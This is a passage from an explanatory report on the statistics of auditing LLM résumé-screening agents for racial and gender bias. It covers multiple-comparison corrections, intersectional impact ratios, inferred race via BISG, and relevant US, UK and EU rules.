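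Vohra and Ravikiran used a statistical model that allowed each résumé and each name its own average score, and they checked whether leaving out each résumé and name in turn changed the results. The model did not let the name effect vary from résumé to résumé, and that variation is the first term in the formula. Their intervals may therefore be too narrow for résumés outside the 12, and they acknowledge that generalising from so few is a weakness.

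### Many comparisons

The risk of a false alarm grows quickly with the number of comparisons. If no name effects existed and the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 36 would need a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) below 0.0014. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real effects. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 2 × 0.05/36 and so on. The last result whose *p*-value falls below its limit counts as significant, as do all those before it. The method is designed to keep the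 average share of false alarms among the significant results below 5%.

Impact ratios also need correction for multiple comparisons when an auditor checks many jobs. Before correction, 136 of the 772 pymetrics positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The Benjamini–Hochberg method reduced this to 82. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to 6. The 54 positions removed by the correction for Black applicants may still include real disparities, and the researchers note that the uncorrected figures could matter to an agency deciding which employers to investigate.

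### Failing to find an effect and showing that it is small

An audit may find no significant name effect because the model is fair or because the sample is too small to detect its bias. To show that an effect is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still count as small, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

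Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the effects Lukk had reported, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In their larger hiring test, the 90% interval for the ranking difference between Black and white names ran from about −0.036 to 0.052 places. This was within the margin, so the test ruled out a difference as large as the one Lukk had reported. The ranking tests in lending and triage were inconclusive because they could rule out only penalties larger than 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively.

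An effect can be both detectable and small. In the hiring ratings, the advantage for Black names was barely distinguishable from zero before correction for multiple comparisons, and the equivalence test put its upper bound at 0.084 points, just inside the equivalence margin.

The conclusion depends on the margin. Their margin shows that the effects are smaller than an earlier study found, but effects that small could still harm applicants. An employer that selects the top 10% of applicants could instead base its margin on the consequences for applicants, setting it at 0.10 standard deviations to keep names from lowering any group's impact ratio below 0.84. It should set the margin before looking at the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to pass.

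### What an employer with 150 applicants can learn

Suppose the agent advances 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 11 of 50 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.34. A z-test would have been significant only if seven or fewer of group B's applicants had advanced, a gap of at least 16 percentage points. With samples this small, the employer can detect a very large disparity but can't tell a moderate one from none.

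A name-swap audit of the same 150 applications can detect much smaller effects because it compares each application with itself. If 12 of the 150 pairs are discordant, a ten-to-two split would be statistically significant, and the name effect would be 5.3 percentage points. Comparing scores makes the audit more sensitive. Suppose applicants' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 15 points, while the differences between two versions of the same application have a standard deviation of 2. With a different pair of names on each application, the audit would usually detect a name effect of about half a point. A comparison of the two groups' average scores would usually detect a gap only if it were about seven points or more.

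The employer can also add old or invented applications to the name-swap audit, whereas the impact ratio requires real applicants. But even a very precise estimate of the effect of names won't show whether the rest of the application puts group B at a disadvantage.

### Pooling over time and across jobs

The employer can get a more precise ratio by combining several rounds of hiring. With the same two-to-one split of applicants, detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 22.5% with 80% power takes about 1,230 applicants, or just over eight rounds of 150. If the employer hires every three months, that is about two years. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations allow evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if the procedure was used in the same way in similar circumstances.

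But few employers are likely to keep the same language model, prompt and cut-off for two years. After a change, the earlier rounds reflect a different system, so a pooled ratio could stay low after the employer fixes a problem or stay high after an update introduces one. The employer also has to repeat a name-swap audit after each change, but can do so immediately instead of waiting for new applicants.

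Pooling across jobs is faster, but it can create a gap that exists in none of them:

| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.43 |

Within each job, the two groups advance at the same rate. The pooled ratio is low only because most of group B applied for the more selective job. Pooling can also hide real disparities, as it did in the pymetrics data.

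The Mantel–Haenszel method, which *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes as common in epidemiology, avoids the false gap by comparing the groups within each job before combining the results. For each job, the auditor multiplies the number selected from group B by the number of applicants from group A, then divides by the job's total number of applicants. This gives 8 for job 1 and 1.6 for job 2, which add up to 9.6. Reversing the groups also gives 9.6, and dividing one total by the other gives a combined ratio of 1. The method keeps most of the precision of a pooled sample, but the result is an average, so a ratio well above 1 in one job can offset a ratio of 0.6 in another.

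## Groups defined by race and sex together

Pooling several jobs can hide opposite gaps in the individual jobs, and pooling men and women can do the same. Suppose a screening agent receives 100 applications from each of four intersectional groups, meaning groups defined by two or more traits at once:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
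| White | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Both races | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

An auditor who compares Black with white applicants, and then women with men, can get an impact ratio of 1.00 both times even if Black men advance half as often as Black women, and white women half as often as white men. A name-swap audit can miss the same pattern if the auditor averages over both sexes to measure the effect of race, and over all races to measure the effect of sex.

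Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one trait depends on the other. Here, women do 20 points better than men among Black applicants and 20 points worse among white applicants. Without an interaction, two disadvantages can still add up, but the separate results for race and sex are enough to predict each combined group's result.

### Black men in the audits of 2024 and 2025

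An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this pattern in GPT-3.5. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, randomized the experience, education and skills, and added names that signalled race and sex. The model scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores relative to white men.

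| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 |
| Black minus white | +0.156 | −0.303 |

Overall, Black candidates scored 0.074 points lower than white candidates, a gap that was not significant at the 5% level. This gap is roughly the average of two opposite ones, since Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. An auditor who reported race and sex separately would have found a clear preference for women and almost no difference by race.

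These are small differences on a 100-point scale. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men advanced 1.4 percentage points less often than white men, and Black women advanced 1.7 points more often. The impact ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.91. An and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, and found differences of about one to three points. They write in the abstract that "many" models were biased against Black men, but in their 2025 VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, they describe the pattern as consistent across all five.

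A better-known result comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which match résumés to jobs by similarity. All three were built on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The researchers put names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether one group's names appeared among the selected résumés significantly more often than the other's. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each comparison:

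| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

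The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, about 23 of the 27, but people often misread it as a share of applicants or decisions. The University of Washington's press release *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) invites this misreading by reporting that the models favoured white-associated names "85% of the time". The figure also does not measure the size of the gaps. A test would count as favouring white names if the split were 93 to 67 among 160 selected résumés, or 5,100 to 4,900 among 10,000. The tests used the same names and three closely related models, so they are not 27 independent pieces of evidence.

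Women's names were significantly favored in more tests than men's names among both Black and white candidates, but men's names were favored in more tests overall. This reversal is possible because counts of significant tests don't reflect the size of each gap, and the top 10% is set separately for each comparison. Average gaps couldn't reverse this way in a balanced set of applications with the same cut-off throughout.

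The choice of names mattered even more. Wilson and Caliskan's white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as their Black names, a ratio chosen to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. They ran this check for race and sex separately but not for the combined groups, so the finding that the models never favored Black men over white men may depend partly on how common the names were.

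### Combined groups in newer models

Recent audits give little support to the idea that current models rank Black men last, but few test it directly. Gao and colleagues found that newer models had stopped favouring white-coded names. They used names for all four combinations of race and sex but published only the separate gaps for race and for sex. Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point advantage for Black-coded names could therefore be the average of 6 points among women and zero among men. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination, but their 36 planned comparisons also treated race and sex separately, so their null results don't rule out a racial gap that differs between women and men.

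In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same profiles under the names of Black, Hispanic and white men and women. In hiring, scores differed significantly between groups for four combinations of model and prompt, even after correction for multiple tests. White men's names received the lowest scores in all four. The effects were 0.16 to 0.31 times the typical variation between repeated requests, so they would change few decisions.

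White men also did worst in a larger test by Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*. He asked 18 models to rate an applicant for an operations manager job, explicitly describing the applicant as, for instance, a young Black woman with a degree. Of eight groups defined by race, sex and education, white men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 92.71 out of 100, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 96.37. White men without degrees came last or second to last in 17 of the 18 models.

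Race, sex and degree hardly interact in producing this 3.66-point gap. Women gained 0.37 points on average, Black applicants 1.14 and degree holders 2.13, which add up to 3.64. Adjusting the overall average for these separate effects predicts a score of 92.86 for white men without degrees, close to the actual 92.71. Unlike in An's study, the separate results would have been enough to predict which group came last. More than half of the gap comes from the degree, which an employer might have a legitimate reason to value, rather than from race and sex.

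Neither study establishes how a current model would treat real applicants. Morla's team used a small set of invented profiles, and real résumés don't state the applicant's race as Chupilkin's prompts did. The effect of a demographic trait can also depend on the applicant's qualifications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash showed little or no average bias against women or people with Arabic-sounding names when it scored invented freelancers. But it penalised minority candidates more heavily when they had a weaker reputation or lacked some of the skills.

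### Fourteen groups and one reference

New York City's audit law also requires impact ratios for the 14 combinations of race and sex, each measured against the highest rate among the 14.

Combined ratios can reveal gaps that separate ratios for race and sex miss. In the Eightfold study by Anzenberg and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick passed the four-fifths rule for women (0.928) and for Black candidates (0.810), but not for Black women (0.744). The lowest combined ratio was 0.906 for Match Score and 0.773 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's lowest ratio was 0.873 for sex, 0.718 for race and 0.603 for the combined groups. Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.63, so most of the drop could come from two separate gaps compounding.

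With 14 groups, the lowest impact ratio tends to be low even if the system treats every group alike. Suppose each group has 40 applicants and a true selection rate of 30%. An average of 12 people per group will advance, but by chance the group with the most will have about 17 and the group with the fewest about 7. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives about 0.43 on average, far below the four-fifths threshold.

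The auditor has compared every other group with the one that did best by chance. If 17 people from that group advance, a group with the expected 12 has a ratio of 0.71, which looks like adverse impact. The problem grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. The table gives the average ratio of the lowest to the highest rate when every group's true rate is 30%.

| Number of groups | 40 applicants in each | 400 applicants in each |
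|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The usual significance test doesn't solve this, because its threshold of 1.96 is meant for two groups chosen in advance, and here the auditor has picked the two most extreme of 14 after seeing the results. For 17 of 40 against 7 of 40, *z* is 2.44, and an auditor who requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference would flag the system.

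Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that most common summaries of differences between groups tend to exaggerate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. These summaries include the ratio of the highest to the lowest result and the average distance from the mean. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can also fail because its intervals may centre on the exaggerated figure.

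Name-swap audits can make the same mistake. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same request. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that the ratio would average about 2.25 even if names had no effect, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. The right comparison is with the spread across six runs of the same request.

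### Ways to correct for it

An auditor can choose a fixed reference, such as white men or all applicants together, before looking at the data. This prevents a group from becoming the reference because it happened to be selected most often by chance. For GPT-4o in Eightfold's study, for example, the impact ratio for Black men is 0.81 compared with Asian men, the most selected group, but 0.92 compared with white men.

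A fixed reference can hide a disparity if the auditor picks the wrong group. If the reference is white men and they do worst, as in Morla's and Chupilkin's results, every other group has a ratio above 1 and no group appears to be at a disadvantage. A fixed reference also leaves half of the original problem in place, because the auditor still looks for the group with the lowest rate, which may be low by chance. In the example with 14 groups, the lowest rate would be only about 0.60 times the rate for all applicants. An employer that has to comply with New York's law must still publish the ratios based on the highest rate.

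Correcting for multiple tests accounts for the search for the most extreme differences between groups. Fourteen groups form 91 pairs, and to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor would need a *z* of about 3.35. With 40 applicants in each group, two selection rates would have to be about 34 percentage points apart, such as 47% and 13%, so a system that selected one group half as often as the others would usually pass.

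A randomisation test also takes the search into account, and Morla's team used a form of it suited to name swaps. For impact ratios, the auditor shuffles the group labels among all 560 applicants, recalculates the lowest ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. If more than 5% of the shuffles produce a ratio as low as the real one, chance could easily explain the real ratio. The test gives one result for all the groups together, so it does not show which group is at a disadvantage. It too can miss real gaps in small samples.

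Hierarchical models take a different approach. They estimate all the groups' rates together and pull each one towards the average, with the strongest pull on the smallest groups. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

*w* × (group's observed rate) + (1 − *w*) × (average rate), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *τ* is how much the true rates vary between groups, and *σ* is the typical chance error in the group's observed rate. Suppose the average rate is 30%, *τ* is 5 percentage points, and the agent advances 15% of one group's applicants:

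| Applicants in the group | Weight on its own rate (*w*) | Estimated rate | Ratio to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | 25.2% | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 17.6% | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 15.3% | 0.51 |

The observed ratio to the average is 0.50 in every row, but the model's estimate for the group of 40 is above the four-fifths line. That estimate is sensible if large gaps are rare. If the agent really selects this group half as often as average, the model understates the disparity because the group is small.

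Some models pull each group's estimated rate towards the rate that race and sex separately would predict, instead of the overall average. This works well when there is little interaction, as in Chupilkin's results. In the table that opened this section, however, race and sex separately predict 30% for every group, so the model would pull the 20% for Black men and the 40% for Black women towards 30%, shrinking the difference the auditor was looking for.

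Hierarchical models can also be hard to fit. Vohra and Ravikiran tried one on their extra ranking data and got an interval five times as wide as in the original sample, although they had four times as much data. The model could not easily separate the effect of race from differences between individual names, since each name belongs to only one race. They switched to a simpler method for all three sets of results.

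Leaving out small groups avoids unstable ratios, but Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise already marginalised people. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), Native Americans and Alaska Natives make up about 2.9% of the US population. If they made up the same share of applicants, an auditor applying New York's 2% cut-off would have to include them in the results by race, but could leave both the men and the women out of the results by race and sex together, since each would be about 1.5% of the data. The paper suggests adding qualitative evidence for groups too small for statistics. Whichever correction an auditor uses, publishing each group's raw counts lets readers see what the correction changed.

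### Which groups each audit can cover

A name-swap audit avoids the problem of small groups, because the auditor can give every application a name from every group. A hundred résumés yield a hundred results for Black women and a hundred for Asian men, all based on the same qualifications. The auditor still has to correct for the number of comparisons, but can add résumés and names until the estimates are precise enough.

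A name-swap audit can only test groups that a name signals. No name indicates that an applicant uses a wheelchair, and few suggest that someone is multiracial or non-binary. Names give only a rough idea of age, and Morla's team left age out because they would have had to state it in the profile. An impact ratio can cover any group whose members identify themselves. Eightfold's results, for instance, include candidates of two or more races, of whom GPT-4o selected 71.0% of the women and 66.8% of the men.

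An auditor can state other traits directly, as Chupilkin did. In his hiring test, describing the applicant as old instead of young lowered the rating by 0.38 points. Real applications usually convey such traits indirectly, through a graduation year or an award, and these details may also change how qualified the applicant appears. Wilson and Caliskan cite an early study in which ChatGPT ranked résumés with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. An auditor who adds such an award has to compare it with an equally impressive one unrelated to disability.

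Each added trait also multiplies the number of groups. Two age bands and a yes/no question about disability would turn New York's 14 combined groups into 56. A name-swap auditor who also states age and disability in words can fill all 56 equally, though this takes more requests to the model. An auditor calculating impact ratios has to divide the same applicants into smaller groups. Lum and colleagues found that even in a widely used US income dataset, some groups defined by race and sex had fewer than 50 people, and many defined by race and ten-year age band had only one person.

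## Applicants whose race or sex is missing or inferred

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio only for applicants whose race or sex is known, and many applicants leave those questions blank. Most of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked this information for some of the people assessed. The auditor can leave these applicants out, or infer their race or sex from details such as a surname and an address. A screening agent may make similar inferences from the text of a résumé, even after the employer has removed the name.

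### When applicants don't answer

Leaving out applicants who don't state their race or sex doesn't distort the impact ratio if, within each group, those who answer are selected as often as those who don't. A lower response rate in one group then only makes that group's selection rate less precise.

Excluding applicants who don't state their race can distort the impact ratio if they advance at a different rate from those who do. Suppose all 400 applicants in group A state their race, and 120 of them (30%) advance. Of the 200 applicants in group B, 30% of the 100 who state their race advance, compared with 10% of the other 100. An auditor who excludes those other 100 gets an impact ratio of 1.00. Group B's true selection rate is 20%, so the true ratio is 0.67.

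The timing of the question can create such a link. Suppose an employer surveys applicants after making its decisions, and 80% of the successful applicants in each group reply but only 40% of the rejected ones. True selection rates of 30% and 20% would then appear as 46% and 33%, giving a ratio of 0.72 instead of 0.67. The ratio moves towards 1 because successful applicants are overrepresented among the replies, even though the two groups follow the same reply pattern. An employer can avoid this by asking when people apply, provided it keeps the answers away from the model and the recruiters.

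An auditor can also calculate how much the missing data could change the impact ratio. Suppose 120 of 400 known applicants from group A advance, 40 of 200 from group B, and 25 of 100 whose group is unknown. The ratio for the known applicants, group B's rate divided by group A's, is 0.67. If the 25 successful unknown applicants all belonged to group A and the 75 rejected ones to group B, the ratio would be 0.43. With the opposite assignment, it would be 1.14. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the ratio can be when the group of 100 out of 700 applicants is unknown. New York City requires employers to publish the number of applicants in the unknown category, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not clearly require them to publish how many of those applicants advanced, which a reader would need for this calculation.

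US health records show that missing race data can distort comparisons between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) examined what happens when patients' race is recorded late. An analyst who looked at high blood pressure in Arkansas in early 2018, before the missing race data arrived, would have seen almost no difference between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, although the complete records showed one. The size and direction of the error varied with the groups, the health outcome and the region, and inferring the missing race from names and addresses did not reliably fix it. Job applicants have different reasons for not answering than patients do, so the direction of the error in hiring could also differ.

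### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts those shares for where the applicant lives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person with surname *s* living in area *g* belongs to group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / [the same product added up over all groups]

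According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity* (2022), the Census Bureau's surname lists give P(*r* | *s*), the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*. Census tables for small areas give P(*g* | *r*), the share of all members of group *r* who live in area *g*.

Take an applicant called Coleman. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Group | Share of Colemans | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Probability |
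|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 0.001% | 0.00065% | 34% |
| Black | 30% | 0.004% | 0.00120% | 63% |
| Other | 5% | 0.001% | 0.00005% | 3% |

The three products add up to 0.00190%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The surname alone suggests that Coleman is white, but the address makes it more likely that Coleman is Black. If the area instead had 0.004% of all white people and 0.001% of all Black people, Coleman would have an 88% probability of being white.

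A later version of the method adds first names by multiplying by one more share. Both versions assume that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, call this assumption often implausible because, for example, relatives who share a surname may live near each other. The census also introduces error because it often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes that some researchers consider the standard version's six categories too broad to reveal the groups that fare worst.

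### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Many users turn the probabilities into labels. Meta, for example, assigns a person to a group when the probability passes 50%, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Under this rule, Coleman would get the label "Black", though some people with that label will be white.

Suppose there are two groups with true selection rates *s*A and *s*B. Of the people labelled A, a share *a* really belong to A, and of the people labelled B, a share *b* really belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to selection, each label's selection rate is a mixture of the two true rates:

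rate for label A = *a* × *s*A + (1 − *a*) × *s*B

rate for label B = *b* × *s*B + (1 − *b*) × *s*A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*s*A − *s*B)

The value of *a* + *b* − 1 is 1 when the labels are perfect, so the auditor sees the whole gap, and 0 when they are no better than chance, so the auditor sees none of it.

Suppose the true rates are 30% for group A and 20% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, and let *a* be 0.9 and *b* be 0.65. The rate for label A is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20%, or 29%. The rate for label B is 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 30%, or 23.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5 and the ratio rises to 0.81, so a system well below the four-fifths threshold appears to meet it.

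Overall accuracy, the usual measure of a labelling method, doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose a method correctly labels 90% of group A's members and 80% of group B's. In a pool with 500 people from each group, its accuracy is 85%, and the measured gap is 71% of the true one. In a pool with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, accuracy rises to 89%, but the measured gap falls to 45% of the true one, because 90 of the 170 people labelled B belong to group A. With the same error rates, a smaller minority group makes up a smaller share of the people given its label.

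An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed gap by *a* + *b* − 1. In the first example, dividing 5.5 by 0.55 recovers the 10-point gap. The auditor has to find *a* and *b* for this pool, ideally by asking a sample of the applicants their race. The correction also enlarges the chance error, so 1,000 applicants with inferred race would provide roughly as much information about the gap as 300 who reported it.

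### When the errors are related to selection

The formula fails if mislabeled applicants advance more or less often than the rest of their group. This is a particular risk in hiring because BISG relies on names, and a screening agent may respond to the same names.

Suppose group A has 100 applicants, all with the right label. Group B also has 100. Half of them have distinctive names and get the label B, and the other half get the label A. The two columns describe two invented models:

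| | Model penalises the distinctive names | Model favours them |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 100 advance | 30 of 100 advance |
| Group B, labelled B | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Group B, labelled A | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| B's true rate divided by A's | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The same figure from the labels | 0.67 | 1.13 |

The first model would appear to break the four-fifths rule when it doesn't. The second would appear to favour group B when group B's applicants actually do worse. The auditor would see the same kind of result whether the model used names on purpose, used them by accident or relied on some other detail that correlates with them.

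*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented lender to show that inferring group from address can cause the same problem. In a high-income neighbourhood, 70 residents belong to group A and 30 to group B. In a low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. An analyst who labels all residents with their neighbourhood's majority group would get rates of 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the only members of group B who got loans are the ones the analyst counts as group A.

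US regulators have used BISG in car lending, where the law generally prevents lenders from asking about race, and it supported a $98 million fine against a large lender. Some later comparisons with self-reported race in mortgage data found that BISG exaggerated disparities, while others found that inferred race understated them. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Errors in the inferred race varied with an area's racial makeup and economic conditions, and remained related to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors, so using inferred race could shrink or enlarge the estimated disparity.

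### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can skip the labels and count each applicant partly in every group. Coleman would count as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.34 of a white one. If *p* is an applicant's probability of belonging to a group, the group's estimated selection rate is

(sum of *p* over the applicants who advanced) / (sum of *p* over all applicants)

Weighting applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to each group includes everyone, whereas assigning labels only above a high probability threshold discards the uncertain cases. Weighting also avoids the need to choose a threshold, a choice that strongly affected the results when Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on mortgage data.

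The weighted estimate is correct, in a large enough sample, if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of selection whatever their race. Otherwise it can be far from the true value. The table applies both methods to the two neighbourhoods. The first two rows use examples by Chen and colleagues, and the third uses the selection rates of 30% and 20% from above. Gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

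| Who gets approved | True gap | From labels | From probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the high-income area, nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| More people in the high-income area, but group B does better than A within each area | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 30% of group A and 20% of group B in both areas | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Probabilities give the right answer in the first row and a better one than labels in the second. In the third row they reveal less than a fifth of the gap, because the lender treats neighbours differently by race and a method based only on neighbourhood cannot detect that. An auditor of a screening agent has the same problem if the agent responds to something that differs between people with the same surname and address, such as a college or a turn of phrase.

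More elaborate methods replace this assumption with another. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded details are taken into account. That may be reasonable for a process that has no access to surnames, but it is a poor fit for a screening agent that reads the name on the résumé, because the assumption rules out any effect of the surname itself.

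Without such an assumption, the data may be consistent with almost any gap between racial groups' approval rates. In the third row of the table, 27 people in one area and 23 in the other are approved. An analyst who knew only those numbers and each area's racial makeup could not rule out a gap of 50 points in either direction. More detailed name and address data would narrow the range, but an auditor who publishes a single ratio based on inferred race should state which assumption produced it.

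### What regulators accept

New York City bans inferred data from its required audits, even when an employer has collected no demographic data of its own. The ban keeps the errors described above out of the published ratios. But the city accepts test data without setting standards for it, so an employer with no demographic data can submit results for invented applicants even though it cannot submit a careful estimate for its real ones. The employer could still study inferred data for its own purposes if other laws allow it.

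Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached a similar view after auditing companies that make AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The audits did not cover generative AI, but the problem of missing data is the same. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), several companies inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone, and generally could not show that the inferences were accurate enough to detect bias. The companies could estimate only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". Candidates often didn't know that these traits were being inferred. One company let recruiters use them to filter people in or out of a list.

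The ICO treats ethnicity that a company deliberately infers as sensitive data, just like ethnicity that a candidate reports, so the company needs a specific legal basis for inferring it. The ICO recommends an optional survey after the recruitment process, which respects candidates' choices but risks the uneven replies described earlier. It suggests checking the tool separately on people who don't answer. This can show that the tool works differently for them, but not whether race is the reason.

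The regulator also considered the records that employers keep on the people they hire, which it calls more accurate than inference, but it doubts that the law allows their reuse for this purpose. These records wouldn't be enough to calculate an impact ratio anyway, because they leave out rejected applicants.

The European Union's AI Act previously let only the providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use these systems, including employers with a screening agent. The new article took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

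The permission applies only when the processing is strictly necessary, and the employer has to record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The employer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. A name-swap audit can use invented applications, so an employer would struggle to justify collecting applicants' ethnicity for one. It has a better argument for collecting ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio, which requires real applicants. The rule against sharing may make it harder to use an outside auditor.

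Article 4a does not mention inference. If inferred ethnicity also counts as sensitive data in the EU, an employer would have to meet the same conditions to use a guess as to use an applicant's own answer, though the guess would be less reliable. The article also doesn't require employers to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same regulation postponed many of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

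### What a model can recover from a redacted résumé

A screening agent can guess an applicant's background without census tables. Employers that hide names hope to prevent such guesses, and *Beyond the Name* tested whether hiding the obvious fields is enough.

The researchers wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a final section on community involvement, activities and interests. One version had no ethnic cues. The other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, each at three levels of obviousness and in two wordings. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because earlier work had suggested that languages were the main cue to ethnicity.

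Nine open-weight models then assigned each résumé to one of the five backgrounds or answered that they couldn't tell. They identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. Every model was always right when the cues were most explicit, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. An audit that used only the most explicit cues would have missed these differences.

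When the models rated the same résumés for the job from 0 to 100, their scores hardly changed, and any effect of ethnicity common to the models was smaller than 0.13 points. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and an employer selected the top 10%, a 0.13-point shift would leave the impact ratio at about 0.96.

The shortlisting decisions are weaker evidence. Every résumé met the mandatory requirements, and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so their decisions could not have revealed a preference. These models might behave differently with borderline candidates.

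A third test shows how easily an audit of redacted résumés could produce a false alarm. When the models had to choose between two résumés, the comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe adverse impact. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and also preferred a résumé with the final section filled in, even if that section contained no ethnic cues. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent disparity disappeared. Ties can hide a slight preference, so the small differences in scores are better evidence that ethnicity had little effect.

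### Gender cues that a model adds itself

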